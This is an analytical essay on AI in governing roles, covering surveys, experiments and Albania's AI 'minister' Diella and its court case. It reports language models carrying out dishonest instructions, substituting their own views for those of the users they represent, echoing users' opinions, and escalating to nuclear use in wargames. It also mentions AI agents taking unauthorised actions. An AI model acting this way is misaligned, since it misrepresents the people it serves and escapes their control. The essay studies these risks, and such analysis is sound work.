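IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), based on a survey of 3,010 adults in ten countries in October 2025, has no question about AI politicians. The university writes new questions each year, so nobody knows whether the 51 per cent has risen or fallen. But one 2025 question comes close to the thought experiment about an AI that governs well. Asked to choose between a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes and a flawless AI boss, 90.3 per cent chose the human. People may not have believed in the flawless boss, and a boss is not a government. Still, their choice is hard to explain if, as instrumentalists hold, people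 care only about results.

### More trust, less control

Survey questions about AI government usually describe it in a sentence or two. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people a fuller description and randomly varied parts of it, so any difference in the answers must come from those variations.

They based the experiment on principal-agent theory, which social scientists use to study what happens when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) whom it can't fully observe. A minister and her civil servants are an example. The usual worry is that the agent has interests of its own. Software has none, but Wuttke and colleagues argue that biased training data or a badly chosen objective can pull its output away from what the principal wants. They also draw on work showing that an agent who knows far more than its principal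 becomes hard to monitor or overrule. From this they derive three problems:

- *Assessability*: the principal can't tell how the system reaches its decisions.
- *Dependency*: the government loses the staff and skills it would need to take the task back.
- *Contestability*: people have no practical way to challenge a decision.

These overlap with Danaher's worry about opacity and with the loss of skills that can make a role hard to recover. Wuttke and colleagues also predict "failure by success", in which AI in government works well at first, so people welcome it and governments use more of it. The three problems become visible only later, when they damage trust in the government as well as in the software.

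The experiment included 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through the online panel Prolific to resemble the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each read three scenarios, about tax returns, welfare applications and bail. Each scenario described, at random, human officials, an AI system with clear benefits, or the same AI system with a paragraph about one of the three problems. People then rated, on seven-point scales, their trust in government and their sense of having lost control.

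Reading about helpful AI that brought faster refunds and lower costs raised people's average trust in the government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised their sense of having lost control over the government from 4.14 to about 4.5. The share who wanted the state to use more AI fell from 45.4 to 23 per cent, perhaps because the scenario already included the AI use they had wanted.

The paragraphs about problems had a much larger effect. The sense of lost control rose to 5.43 for dependency and assessability and 5.36 for contestability, and trust fell below its level under human officials. Between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of people now wanted the state to use less AI, even though they had also read about the benefits.

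The contestability scenario for tax resembles the hospital tender. By law a human auditor must sign every assessment, but staff cuts have left the auditors with so many that they approve most of them unread. People reacted almost as strongly to this as to the other two problems. They evidently don't think an auditor's signature gives them much control if nobody reads the assessment, so the support for "human supervision" in the 2024 survey may not extend to everything a ministry calls supervision.

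However, the descriptions of the problems are loaded. In the tax scenarios, the authority is "at the mercy of the AI system", the manufacturer "stubbornly refuses" to disclose its rules, and progress has become "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". The dependency scenario describes a failure that has already happened, in which the system made systematic errors and no one left at the tax office could find the cause. Almost anyone would lose trust in a government that had let this happen. The experiment shows that people react badly when dependency has gone wrong, but not that they would object to a modest risk of it.

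The comparison with human officials also has a weakness. In the tax scenario, the officials are slow and make careless mistakes, while the AI is quick and cheap, so the extra trust may come from the faster refund and have little to do with AI. A scenario with equally fast human officials would help to separate the two. It is also unclear how much of the anger is about AI and how much is about unaccountable government in general, which a scenario with human officials whose decisions nobody can understand or challenge would help to show. People who read about ordinary officials already scored slightly above the midpoint for lost control.

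Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are hypothetical and their sample isn't random. "Failure by success" is also a claim about what happens over years, whereas their participants took about six and a half minutes to finish. Opinion might sour as people learn more, as Wuttke and colleagues predict, or people might get used to the systems and stop thinking about them. Some evidence suggests that real failures affect public opinion. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* describes a review of government AI projects that identified public resistance as a potential challenge in almost half of them, and says earlier high-profile failures partly shaped people's concerns.

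In an older experiment, reported in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) asked people to judge decisions made by EU politicians, by an AI system alone, or by both together. People tended to see the AI system on its own as illegitimate. They thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone, but they rated the process and results of joint decisions about as highly as those of politicians' decisions. Similarly, in the 2024 survey, far more people accepted AI under supervision than AI alone.

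### What people do when they can delegate

Survey respondents face no consequences for their answers and don't have to live with the system they approve. In some experiments, however, participants can hand a real task to a machine and gain or lose money as a result.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis and colleagues gave people tasks in which they could earn more by cheating, such as by reporting a higher die roll than the true one. Some participants had to give a machine exact rules for the task, while others could choose its training data or set a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Participants who chose the data or set a goal cheated more than those who wrote rules. A person who would not write "report a six every time" may be willing to choose "maximise profit" and let the machine work out how.

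This is worrying for government, where vague goals are normal. If a minister tells a procurement system to "get the hospital built within budget", it might hide a safety report without being told to. She may prefer not to know how it kept to the budget, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with her instructions. With a human deputy, she would have to worry that he might refuse or tell someone.

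In the same project, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for large language models. The instructions weren't always more dishonest when the agent was a machine, but the machines were far more likely to carry out the fully dishonest ones. Explicit prohibitions aimed at the specific task reduced the machines' compliance, but usually by less than one would want. Newer models may refuse more often, so the exact rates matter less than the kind of test. The test is directly relevant to AI-enabled coups, because a plotter needs agents who won't refuse. But a model that misreports a die roll might still refuse to arrest members of parliament, which is a far more serious wrong.

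Delegation can also make people behave better. Researchers study this with the collective-risk dilemma, a game in which a group must raise a set sum or probably lose everything. Suppose six players have €40 each and need to raise €120 between them. If they fall short, there is a 90 per cent chance that they all lose whatever they kept. If the other five pay €20 each, a player who also pays €20 keeps the other €20 for certain. If she pays nothing, the group falls short, and her €40 is worth only €4 on average. But if nobody else pays, she ends up with an average of €2 if she pays €20 and €4 if she pays nothing. As in Grace's stag hunt, each player should contribute if she trusts the others to do so.

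In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022), people could choose an artificial agent to play a game of this kind for them. Groups that delegated cooperated more and reached the target more often than groups that played for themselves. One explanation is that delegating commits people in advance, so they can't hold back a payment during the game because they want to keep the money or are angry that someone else paid too little. The benefit was weaker in groups that mixed people and agents, and participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people would.

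These results don't conflict with those of Köbis and colleagues. In both cases the machine does what its owner chose beforehand and does not reconsider. Reconsidering is harmful when a group has a good plan that its members are tempted to abandon, but useful when the plan is to cheat. A government that wants to keep a promise might therefore gain from an agent that can't depart from its instructions, but citizens who fear an unlawful order need agents who can refuse it.

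Nobody knows which effect would be stronger across a whole society. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest as an open question. It cites experiments in which a few very simple programs improved a group's behaviour. For example, bots that acted partly at random helped people coordinate across a network, and bots that always cooperated kept cooperation going among more selfish people.

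But they warn that models of such groups usually assume the artificial agents act independently. In practice, a company may own many of them, or they may work for an interest group. Five per cent of agents cooperating unconditionally could steady a group, but a firm that controlled those agents could also decide when they stop. The players in the collective-risk game each chose an agent to spend their own money, so their results are better evidence about personal delegates than about an AI minister. Most citizens would not have chosen the minister, and its decisions would bind them all.

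### Whether people would back a limit

Judging by the surveys, a party that proposed an AI politician would find some supporters, especially among the young, and might find many more if it also promised to cut the number of politicians. The surveys don't show that people would accept a particular system once they knew who had built it, what it would decide and how to appeal its decisions. Votes for actual AI candidates are a harder test. Even if a majority accepted such a system, that alone would not settle whether the system had the right to rule the minority who refused.

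The evidence for limits looks stronger at first. In IE University's 2019 survey, 72 per cent wanted governments to limit how many jobs businesses can give to machines. In the 2023 edition, 68 per cent of Europeans wanted government restrictions on AI, according to IE University's *European Tech Insights* (2025). In 2024, 86.5 per cent wanted governments to get citizens' approval before using AI for the kinds of decision in the table above.

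These figures are as suspect as the 51 per cent. The 2019 question described the limit on machines as a way to prevent unemployment, much as the 2021 question described an algorithm that would maximise people's interests. Respondents give up nothing by saying that governments should ask for citizens' approval, and someone who likes automated tax returns can still want to be consulted. It is also hard to approve or reject something without information, and IE University found that 60.9 per cent of people were not aware of their government using AI in public services. In a small sample of public servants, only 54.5 per cent thought governments should ask for approval first, so the people who would run the systems may be much less keen on consultation than the public.

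A limit also needs someone to enforce it. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI. This matters for planning an international agreement, because voters may want a rule and still distrust every government that could enforce it. But people who trust a government to regulate AI may not want it to keep AI out of political office.

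None of these surveys tests Claim B, because none measures whether people would keep a limit that other countries ignored. Someone may oppose AI commanders and still want her own country to have them if its rival does. A better question would offer three choices: a ban whatever other countries do, a ban only if they agree to one, or no ban. If most people chose the second, public opinion would support a treaty but do little to hold back a government acting alone.

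A country can more easily limit AI in domestic roles, because refusing to let AI decide parole does it little harm if its neighbour goes ahead. The 2024 results suggest that such a limit could be popular. Most people opposed AI parole decisions in every country surveyed except Romania, including 72.5 per cent in Spain, where support for algorithms in parliament had been highest three years earlier. A ban on AI in visa decisions would split the public almost evenly, and a ban on AI in tax offices would probably fail.

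## Tests of AI systems in governing roles

Most people who answer surveys about AI politicians have never seen one at work. A few research teams have tested language models in the roles of representative, mediator and head of government. The results bound nobody, so these tests give only limited evidence of how a model would act in office.

### Following voters or judging for them

Political theorists distinguish delegates, who vote as their constituents would, from trustees, who vote as they think best for their constituents. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, when he told voters in Bristol that a representative betrays them if he sacrifices his judgment to their opinion. Designers of AI representatives face the same choice, and *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it matters.

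The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 fictional Americans. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on behalf of each person on ten contested proposals, such as raising the minimum wage, and on five where experts largely agree, such as vaccinating schoolchildren. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how well the person would fare after a "yes" and after a "no", and a formula turned the scores into a vote. Each model also gave its own opinion of every proposal, called its default, without seeing a biography.

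In the simpler of two formulas, an option is worth α × (short-term score) + (1 − α) × (long-term score). Suppose a model scores a tax for a new hospital at 30 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and scores having no tax at 60 and 50. The tax is then worth 80 − 50α and having no tax is worth 50 + 10α, so the trustee votes for the tax if α is below 0.5. Whoever sets α therefore decides this vote, and can do so without knowing anything about the voter.

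With most of the weight on the long term, all four trustees moved towards their own defaults on the contested proposals. GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63 per cent of the time as a delegate and 83 per cent as a trustee, and the other models rose by 11 to 15 points. Average support for more immigration went from 59 to 92 per cent. The shift was very uneven across voters:

| Voters | Delegate's votes matching the model's default | Trustee's votes matching it |
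|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank from 73 points to 24. A parliament of such trustees would disagree much less than the country does, even though nobody had been persuaded to change their mind.

Trustees did better where experts agree. Votes cast for Republicans matched the expert view 87 per cent of the time, up from 68, and average support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. But every model's default also matched the experts on all five proposals, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees reasoned their way to the expert view or fell back on their defaults.

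The voters were fictional, so nobody could ask them whether the delegate had predicted their votes correctly or the trustee had served their interests. It is also hard to estimate what a policy will do for someone over 30 years without forming a view of the policy, so a trustee's own opinions will almost inevitably affect its votes. Human trustees' opinions affect their votes too, but human trustees belong to different parties and voters can replace them.

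### Political bias in an adviser

The models' defaults on the contested proposals were more often liberal than conservative. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier tests with similar results. Researchers usually gave models a multiple-choice questionnaire about politics. Models trained only on large collections of text reflected a wide range of opinion, while models trained further to avoid harmful output tended to choose progressive and libertarian answers.

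Summerfield and colleagues think these questionnaires misrepresent ordinary use. When a model can answer in its own words, it usually gives both sides and states that it has no political opinions. It will also readily argue as a Republican or a Democrat if a user asks. Their review covers models from 2024 and earlier, and later ones may behave differently.

The free answers are the better guide to how a model would help an official who wants the arguments for and against a new road. But a legislator has to vote yes or no, and a procurement system has to name a winner, much as a model answering a questionnaire has to choose an option. A bias that hardly shows in decision support could therefore matter a lot once the system has decision authority.

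Models can also be biased towards the views of whoever is using them. People who rate answers during training tend to reward the ones they agree with, so models learn to echo the user. An AI adviser might then favour its minister's views, and a questionnaire that gives the model no sign of the user's views wouldn't reveal this.

### Finding common ground

AI has had its most favourable results as a mediator, a role in which it has no power to decide anything. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a group writes down an opinion, the system drafts a statement they might all accept, and it revises the draft after they criticise it. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) note in *HABERMOLT* that people in a large British study preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators.

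Summerfield and colleagues describe two other encouraging results. In one experiment, a model suggested politer wording to Americans who were arguing about gun control. The participants accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, which improved the conversation and led opponents to show more respect for each other's right to disagree. In mixed groups of Afghan citizens, adding a language model widened the range of ideas that women contributed.

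These experiments involved real people who disagreed with each other, so they are better evidence than votes cast for fictional people. They suggest that a parliamentary committee or a citizens' assembly could use such a mediator, since the members would remain free to reject its drafts. But it is easier to endorse a statement than to pay for what it proposes. Residents who agree on "better access to healthcare" may disagree about whether to build a hospital or a road. The mediator's drafts can also leave out the point that mattered most to a minority.

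### Agents that speak for absent people

A mediator saves its users little time, because they still have to write, read and come back. Low and colleagues tried to remove this burden with Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate while their users are away. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views, and regularly looks for debates to join. In each debate, it writes an opinion for her, may propose a joint statement, and ranks all the proposals. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the proposals in pairs, then picks the winner. When the team wrote its analysis, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions across 140 debates.

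The analysis measured how similar the opinions within each debate were, on the reasoning that agents that faithfully represented different people should differ. It didn't ask users whether their agents' opinions matched their own. Average similarity was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from their notes and 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar (0.747).

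Low and colleagues suspect that the agents were expressing the model's own view of a topic instead of the user's. If so, agents meant to be delegates were drifting towards their defaults, much as the trustees did. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users chose whether to do one. People with unusual or strong views may have been more willing, which would explain part of the difference.

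Users could correct anything their agent had written, and a weekly email pointed them to an action that looked likely to misrepresent them. But only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Correcting an agent's notes didn't change the opinions it had already submitted in other debates, so the more opinions an agent had submitted, the more its user had to correct. This is a bad sign for Hidalgo's digital twins, which also rely on their owners to catch mistakes.

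When someone proposed a new statement, the site placed it in the middle of each absent agent's ranking until the agent returned. The group's "consensus" could therefore also depend temporarily on rankings that neither the users nor their agents had made.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a joint statement, using data from ten debates and two AI judges. The table shows two of the methods. Each percentage is the share of comparisons in which the judge thought the statement represented a user better than a simple AI summary did, counting only comparisons where the judge gave a consistent answer. The scores out of 5 are for how ready the statement was to put into practice.

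| Method | GPT judge: representative | Claude judge: representative | GPT judge: practical | Claude judge: practical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own method | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

They conclude that a statement has to become somewhat less representative to be practical, since a proposal that names an actor and a deadline will lose some supporters. This is plausible, and the GPT judge's scores support it strongly. But by the Claude judge's scores, the specific statements were almost as representative as Habermolt's and about twice as practical. Asking the users is the obvious way to check, since the judges disagree so much.

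Habermolt is a site for volunteers, and its debates decide nothing. People might check their agents more carefully if a law depended on the debates, but lobbyists would then have a reason to flood them with their own agents.

### Leaders in a simulated crisis

The worst results for AI come from games in which models lead armed states. Rivera and colleagues ran an early set of these games with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. The models chose peaceful actions more often, but most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones.

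In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave newer models a longer and more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Each model played one of the 21 games against a copy of itself and filled 14 of the 42 leader roles overall. The table shows how often each model reached or exceeded each level of escalation.

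| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat against cities | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the lines held before the crisis, and this made up 6.9 per cent of all choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

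GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. It was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. When there was a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold in every game and won six of eight.

### How much the game encouraged escalation

Many headlines reported that AI had used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The figure is Payne's own, but it includes every game in which either leader crossed the tactical threshold at least once. The average game involved about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 10 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, about 96 per cent of games would include at least one crossing (1 − 0.9^31). The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* reports that at most 11 per cent of any model's actions were at or above the threshold. The 95 per cent figure may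 also include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon, because two of the levels above the threshold are threats.

The post mainly criticises a rule that simulated accidents. Once a leader chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with one up to three steps more extreme, and never with a milder one. Two of the three all-out wars began this way. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and a set of tactical strikes in the other, so it never deliberately chose the all-out war recorded in the table. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

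The scoring also rewarded aggression. The leader who took the more extreme action gained territory, and one who gained enough won outright. Every game had a winner, even the ones that ended in all-out nuclear war. The instructions encouraged aggression too. In one scenario, the model was told that hesitation meant annihilation and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, it was told that backing down would cost the state its allies. A model that took these instructions seriously had little reason to concede.

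But the rules don't explain everything. In the scenario about allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, although one side was slowly losing ground. The reason deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour is less clear, because most scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes, such as the survival of the regime.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. Books on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve but say much less about how to accept defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. They also object that researchers can learn about language models from such games, but not about human leaders. That matters less to a government considering using a language model, but it would still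 need to know whether people do better in the same game, and no people played this one. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but such models already advise human strategists. An adviser that never suggests a concession narrows the options a president considers, even if she makes every decision herself. The games don't measure how often a president would follow such advice. They also limit the models to a fixed list of actions, but AI agents with access to real networks can take actions nobody authorised, as several did in 2026.

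Newer versions have replaced all three models, so a defence ministry would have to run its own tests before buying one, and its choice would depend on how it scored them. Of these three, a ministry that counted games won would have chosen Claude Sonnet 4, which won eight of its twelve games against other models and threatened cities most often. One that wanted the model least likely to cross the nuclear threshold in the tests would have chosen GPT-5.2, which looked safe in nearly every game without a deadline.

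## AI ministers, AI candidates and automated administration in practice

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet that included Diella, an AI system his government called the world's first AI minister. Journalists, prosecutors and judges have since looked into Diella or the agency behind it, so the government's promises can now be compared with the record.

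### From chatbot to cabinet

Diella started work on 19 January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for public services. AKSHI, the National Agency for the Information Society, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. By September 2025 it had recorded 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital stamp, according to government figures in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. Online services like this can reduce petty corruption. Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, which relays a *New York Times* report, describes how people used to bribe officials to get documents and appointments quickly. But awarding a contract to build a hospital requires much more judgment than helping someone apply for a certificate.

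The September announcement suggested a far larger role for Diella, with authority to make decisions. It would "manage and award all public tenders", according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025), and Rama said tenders would become 100 per cent free of corruption. But Rama also said, as quoted in El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), that the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella. It would only process data and give quick answers, which is decision support.

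The two descriptions don't fit together, because officials who keep the final decision can still take bribes.

The announcement went further than the legal documents. The president appointed Rama as prime minister by decree on 12 September and the cabinet by a second decree on 15 September. The decrees gave Rama responsibility for setting up and running a "virtual minister" but didn't list Diella among the ministers.

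Albania's parliament met on 18 September to vote on the new government, and two large screens showed the avatar giving a three-minute speech. It said that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that opposition members banged on their tables until the speaker closed the session after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote, and the cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

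Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. They also feared that Diella would be loyal to Rama, because AKSHI reports directly to the prime minister. His jokes did little to reassure them. Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht* quotes him calling Diella his daughter and "very loyal to her father".

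Kayser-Bril explained in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* how an AI minister could make corruption easier. Rigging a tender is usually risky because the official and the firm have to conspire. If a program that nobody can audit picks the winner, someone could alter its code or training data to favour certain firms and leave no trace. Published criteria and records that outsiders could check would reduce this risk. The government said Diella's decisions would be auditable, but by August 2026 it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

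The actor Anila Bisha sued for €1 million over the use of her face and voice for the avatar (Shehu 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). She says she licensed them for one year for a chatbot, and learned about the ministerial role while watching the cabinet presentation at home. The government says her claim has no basis.

### The case against the agency

In December 2025, a court placed senior AKSHI officials, including the director and her deputy, under house arrest at the request of Albania's special prosecutors against corruption and organised crime. Prosecutors accuse the two of rigging tenders to favour a criminal group. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises an Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project investigation that describes alleged kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors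 also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The authorities have seized property and money worth over €40 million.

No court has convicted any of the accused. As of August 2026, they had been charged but not indicted, and the investigation was still open. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* shows that the director had left her post by November and still had to report to prosecutors. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders, and nobody has reported any sign that the accused used Diella in the alleged scheme.

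So the case is not evidence that an AI system became corrupt, but the methods prosecutors describe do raise doubts about whether one could have prevented this kind of corruption. They say that the accused set unlawful criteria to favour certain companies and frightened competitors into dropping their appeals. Neither method depends on dishonest scoring. Suppose a ministry requires every bidder for a hospital to have built two hospitals with a rooftop helipad since 2019, and only one firm has. An AI system that scored every bid correctly would still choose that firm. If another bidder was too frightened to complain, the system would have no complaint to consider.

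AI could still help prosecutors and auditors without holding a cabinet post. A program that compared thousands of old tenders might detect that one agency's criteria regularly exclude all but one bidder, or that the same firms keep withdrawing their appeals. It would be most useful if it belonged to someone other than the agency under suspicion.

### Whether Diella improved procurement

The strongest claim in Diella's favour appears in Charter 97 (2026), a news site that seems to have reprinted the *New York Times* report. It says experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations found that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, although Albania's compliance with EU standards in this area remained "problematic".

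The analysis is probably a joint brief by four think tanks, *Albania's EU Accession Sprint* (Zweers, Bechev and colleagues, 2025). The brief is based on a visit to Tirana on 5–7 October 2025, less than four weeks after Rama presented his minister. That is too soon to measure an effect on procurement, since a single large tender can take longer. Nič and Xaviereff (2025), who published the brief for the German Council, also list public procurement among the reforms that were "still pending".

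Later reports make the claim very hard to believe. In January 2026, Antena 3 reported that Diella was helping people with online services and would "soon" judge bids. In May, Brojka argued in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (2026) that the government's ambition had outpaced the legal, institutional and technical foundations it needed.

The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network then looked for Diella's role in tenders and could not establish one. The head of Albania's procurement agency told its reporters that the project was still in development and officials had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. The Spanish news agency EFE relayed this in September 2026, in a report carried by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Diella therefore can't have improved the award of contracts a year earlier, before its specifications were finished.

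The experts may have meant Albania's other digital reforms or repeated what officials told them. Either way, their claim isn't evidence that an AI minister improves procurement. Nobody has reported a tender that Diella decided, so its case doesn't show that an AI minister would fail at procurement either.

Diella's ministerial title did bring Albania some benefits. In February 2026, Diella won an award for government innovation in Dubai, chosen from more than 1,500 entries. Andreas Schieder, who follows Albania's EU membership bid for the European Parliament, told Euronews in November 2025 that Diella was about changing how people perceive public procurement and that it sent "a strong signal to foreign investors". That may be true, but a government can send such a signal without changing how it awards contracts. Von Rechenberg, in *Warum Albaniens virtuelle Ministerin mehr Schein als Sein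 ist*, reports an investigative journalist's view that Rama used global interest in AI to distract people from corruption in procurement. The government didn't answer his request for comment.

### What the Constitutional Court decided

The opposition Democratic Party challenged the decrees in the Constitutional Court, which agreed in November 2025 to hear the case in full, according to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025). Thirty-nine of the party's members of parliament argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new kind of ministry and giving the prime minister responsibilities with no basis in law. They also argued that only real people may hold government office.

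On 8 October 2026, the court rejected their request by a majority, and the decrees stayed in force. It published its reasons on 9 November. The court considered three ways of reviewing the decrees and decided that none was open to these applicants. Radio Nacional (2026) gives the fullest account.

| Possible ground for review | Why the court rejected it |
|---|---|
| The decrees lay down a general rule that conflicts with the constitution | They concern one person, the prime minister, and don't by themselves create new powers or institutions |
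| One state institution has taken another's powers | The members of parliament had not identified a power of their own that the decrees infringed |
| An office-holder is not eligible for the post | Diella is not a member of the cabinet or any other constitutional office-holder |

The court described Diella as an AI platform for processing procurement data, with no physical form, legal personality or capacity to act independently. The rules on who may become a minister therefore don't apply to it. The court agreed with the opposition that software can't be a minister, which is partly why the opposition lost.

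The court also set out principles for other uses of AI by the state. AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the constitution and the law give to public bodies and officials. If its results may affect people's rights, its use needs a clear and predictable legal basis, human oversight, protection against bias, and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with the data. The official or body to whom the law gives the power always remains responsible and cannot use technology as an excuse. Under this principle, the answer to the opposition's question about whom to hold responsible is that official or body, not the programmer.

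*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional. A third agreed with the result but thought the majority should have stopped after finding that the decrees contained no general rule. He worried that ruling on questions nobody had asked might make it harder for people to bring those questions to the court later.

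ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that Albania's Constitutional Court never confirmed that an AI minister would be constitutional, though the headline of Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) could give the impression that Diella's appointment was found constitutional. The court's reasoning suggests that an AI minister would be unconstitutional. A law letting software award contracts by itself would be a general rule, so the court could presumably review it, and it would conflict with the principle that AI can't replace an official's powers.

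The ruling does much less to prevent Diella from in effect making decisions that officials then sign. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that the court accepted that setting up the platform is within the prime minister's powers. He could therefore have Diella rank every bid in the country while officials sign the results. The court requires human oversight, but officials who sign every ranking unread, as in the second year of the hospital tender, might appear to provide it. A losing bidder could try to prove that nobody had really checked the ranking if it could find out how long the official spent on the file.

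Albania's next project will also be decision support. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* describes 83 AI assistants for members of parliament, which the government expected to have working by the end of 2026. They would transcribe sessions, brief members on debates they had missed, explain EU law and suggest responses during debates. Rama's party holds 83 of the 140 seats in parliament. Help with EU law would be useful to any legislator. But if a government agency supplied the assistants and they suggested the government's preferred response to all 83 members, they would make it easier for the prime minister to control his party, and would therefore fail Schneier and Sanders's test.

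### AI on the ballot

Candidates have tried to bring AI into office by election instead of appointment. The earliest attempts were mostly publicity. In 2017, a Russian video blogger started a petition for Alisa, a virtual assistant made by the technology company Yandex, to run for president. Kayser-Bril found no sign that he tried to register it. A group in New Zealand presented SAM, a chatbot that was supposed to represent everyone's wishes and might one day run for office. Its last post was in March 2018, two years before the next general election.

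Later projects went further, but electoral law nearly always requires a candidate to be a person, so each project needed a human who would hold the seat and promise to follow the software.

| Project | Election | Who would have held the office | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | None | Nobody stood | Never on a ballot |
| "AI mayor" | Tama City, Japan, 2018 | Michihito Matsuda | 4,013 votes, last of three candidates |
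| Synthetic Party | Danish general election, 2022 | The party's human members | Too few signatures to stand |
| Andrew Gray's campaign | Parliamentary seat in northern England, 2023 | Andrew Gray | 99 of about 36,000 votes |
| AI Steve | Parliamentary seat in Brighton, England, 2024 | Steve Endacott | 179 votes |
| VIC | Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2024 | Victor Miller | 327 of about 11,500 votes |
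| Gaitana IA | Colombian congress, March 2026 | Carlos Redondo and Alba Rinco | Not in the pre-election reports |

These projects gave the software different jobs. Matsuda campaigned with a robot's face on his posters and promised that AI would make city policy fairer. The Synthetic Party, which a Danish artists' collective helped to found, took its programme from a model trained on the texts of fringe parties, and hoped to represent the roughly one in five Danes who don't vote. Shortly before the election, it had collected around a dozen of the roughly 20,000 signatures it needed. Endacott, a businessman, let residents discuss policy with an AI version of himself and said he would vote in parliament as they directed. Gray planned to use Polis, software that groups people's opinions and finds points of agreement.

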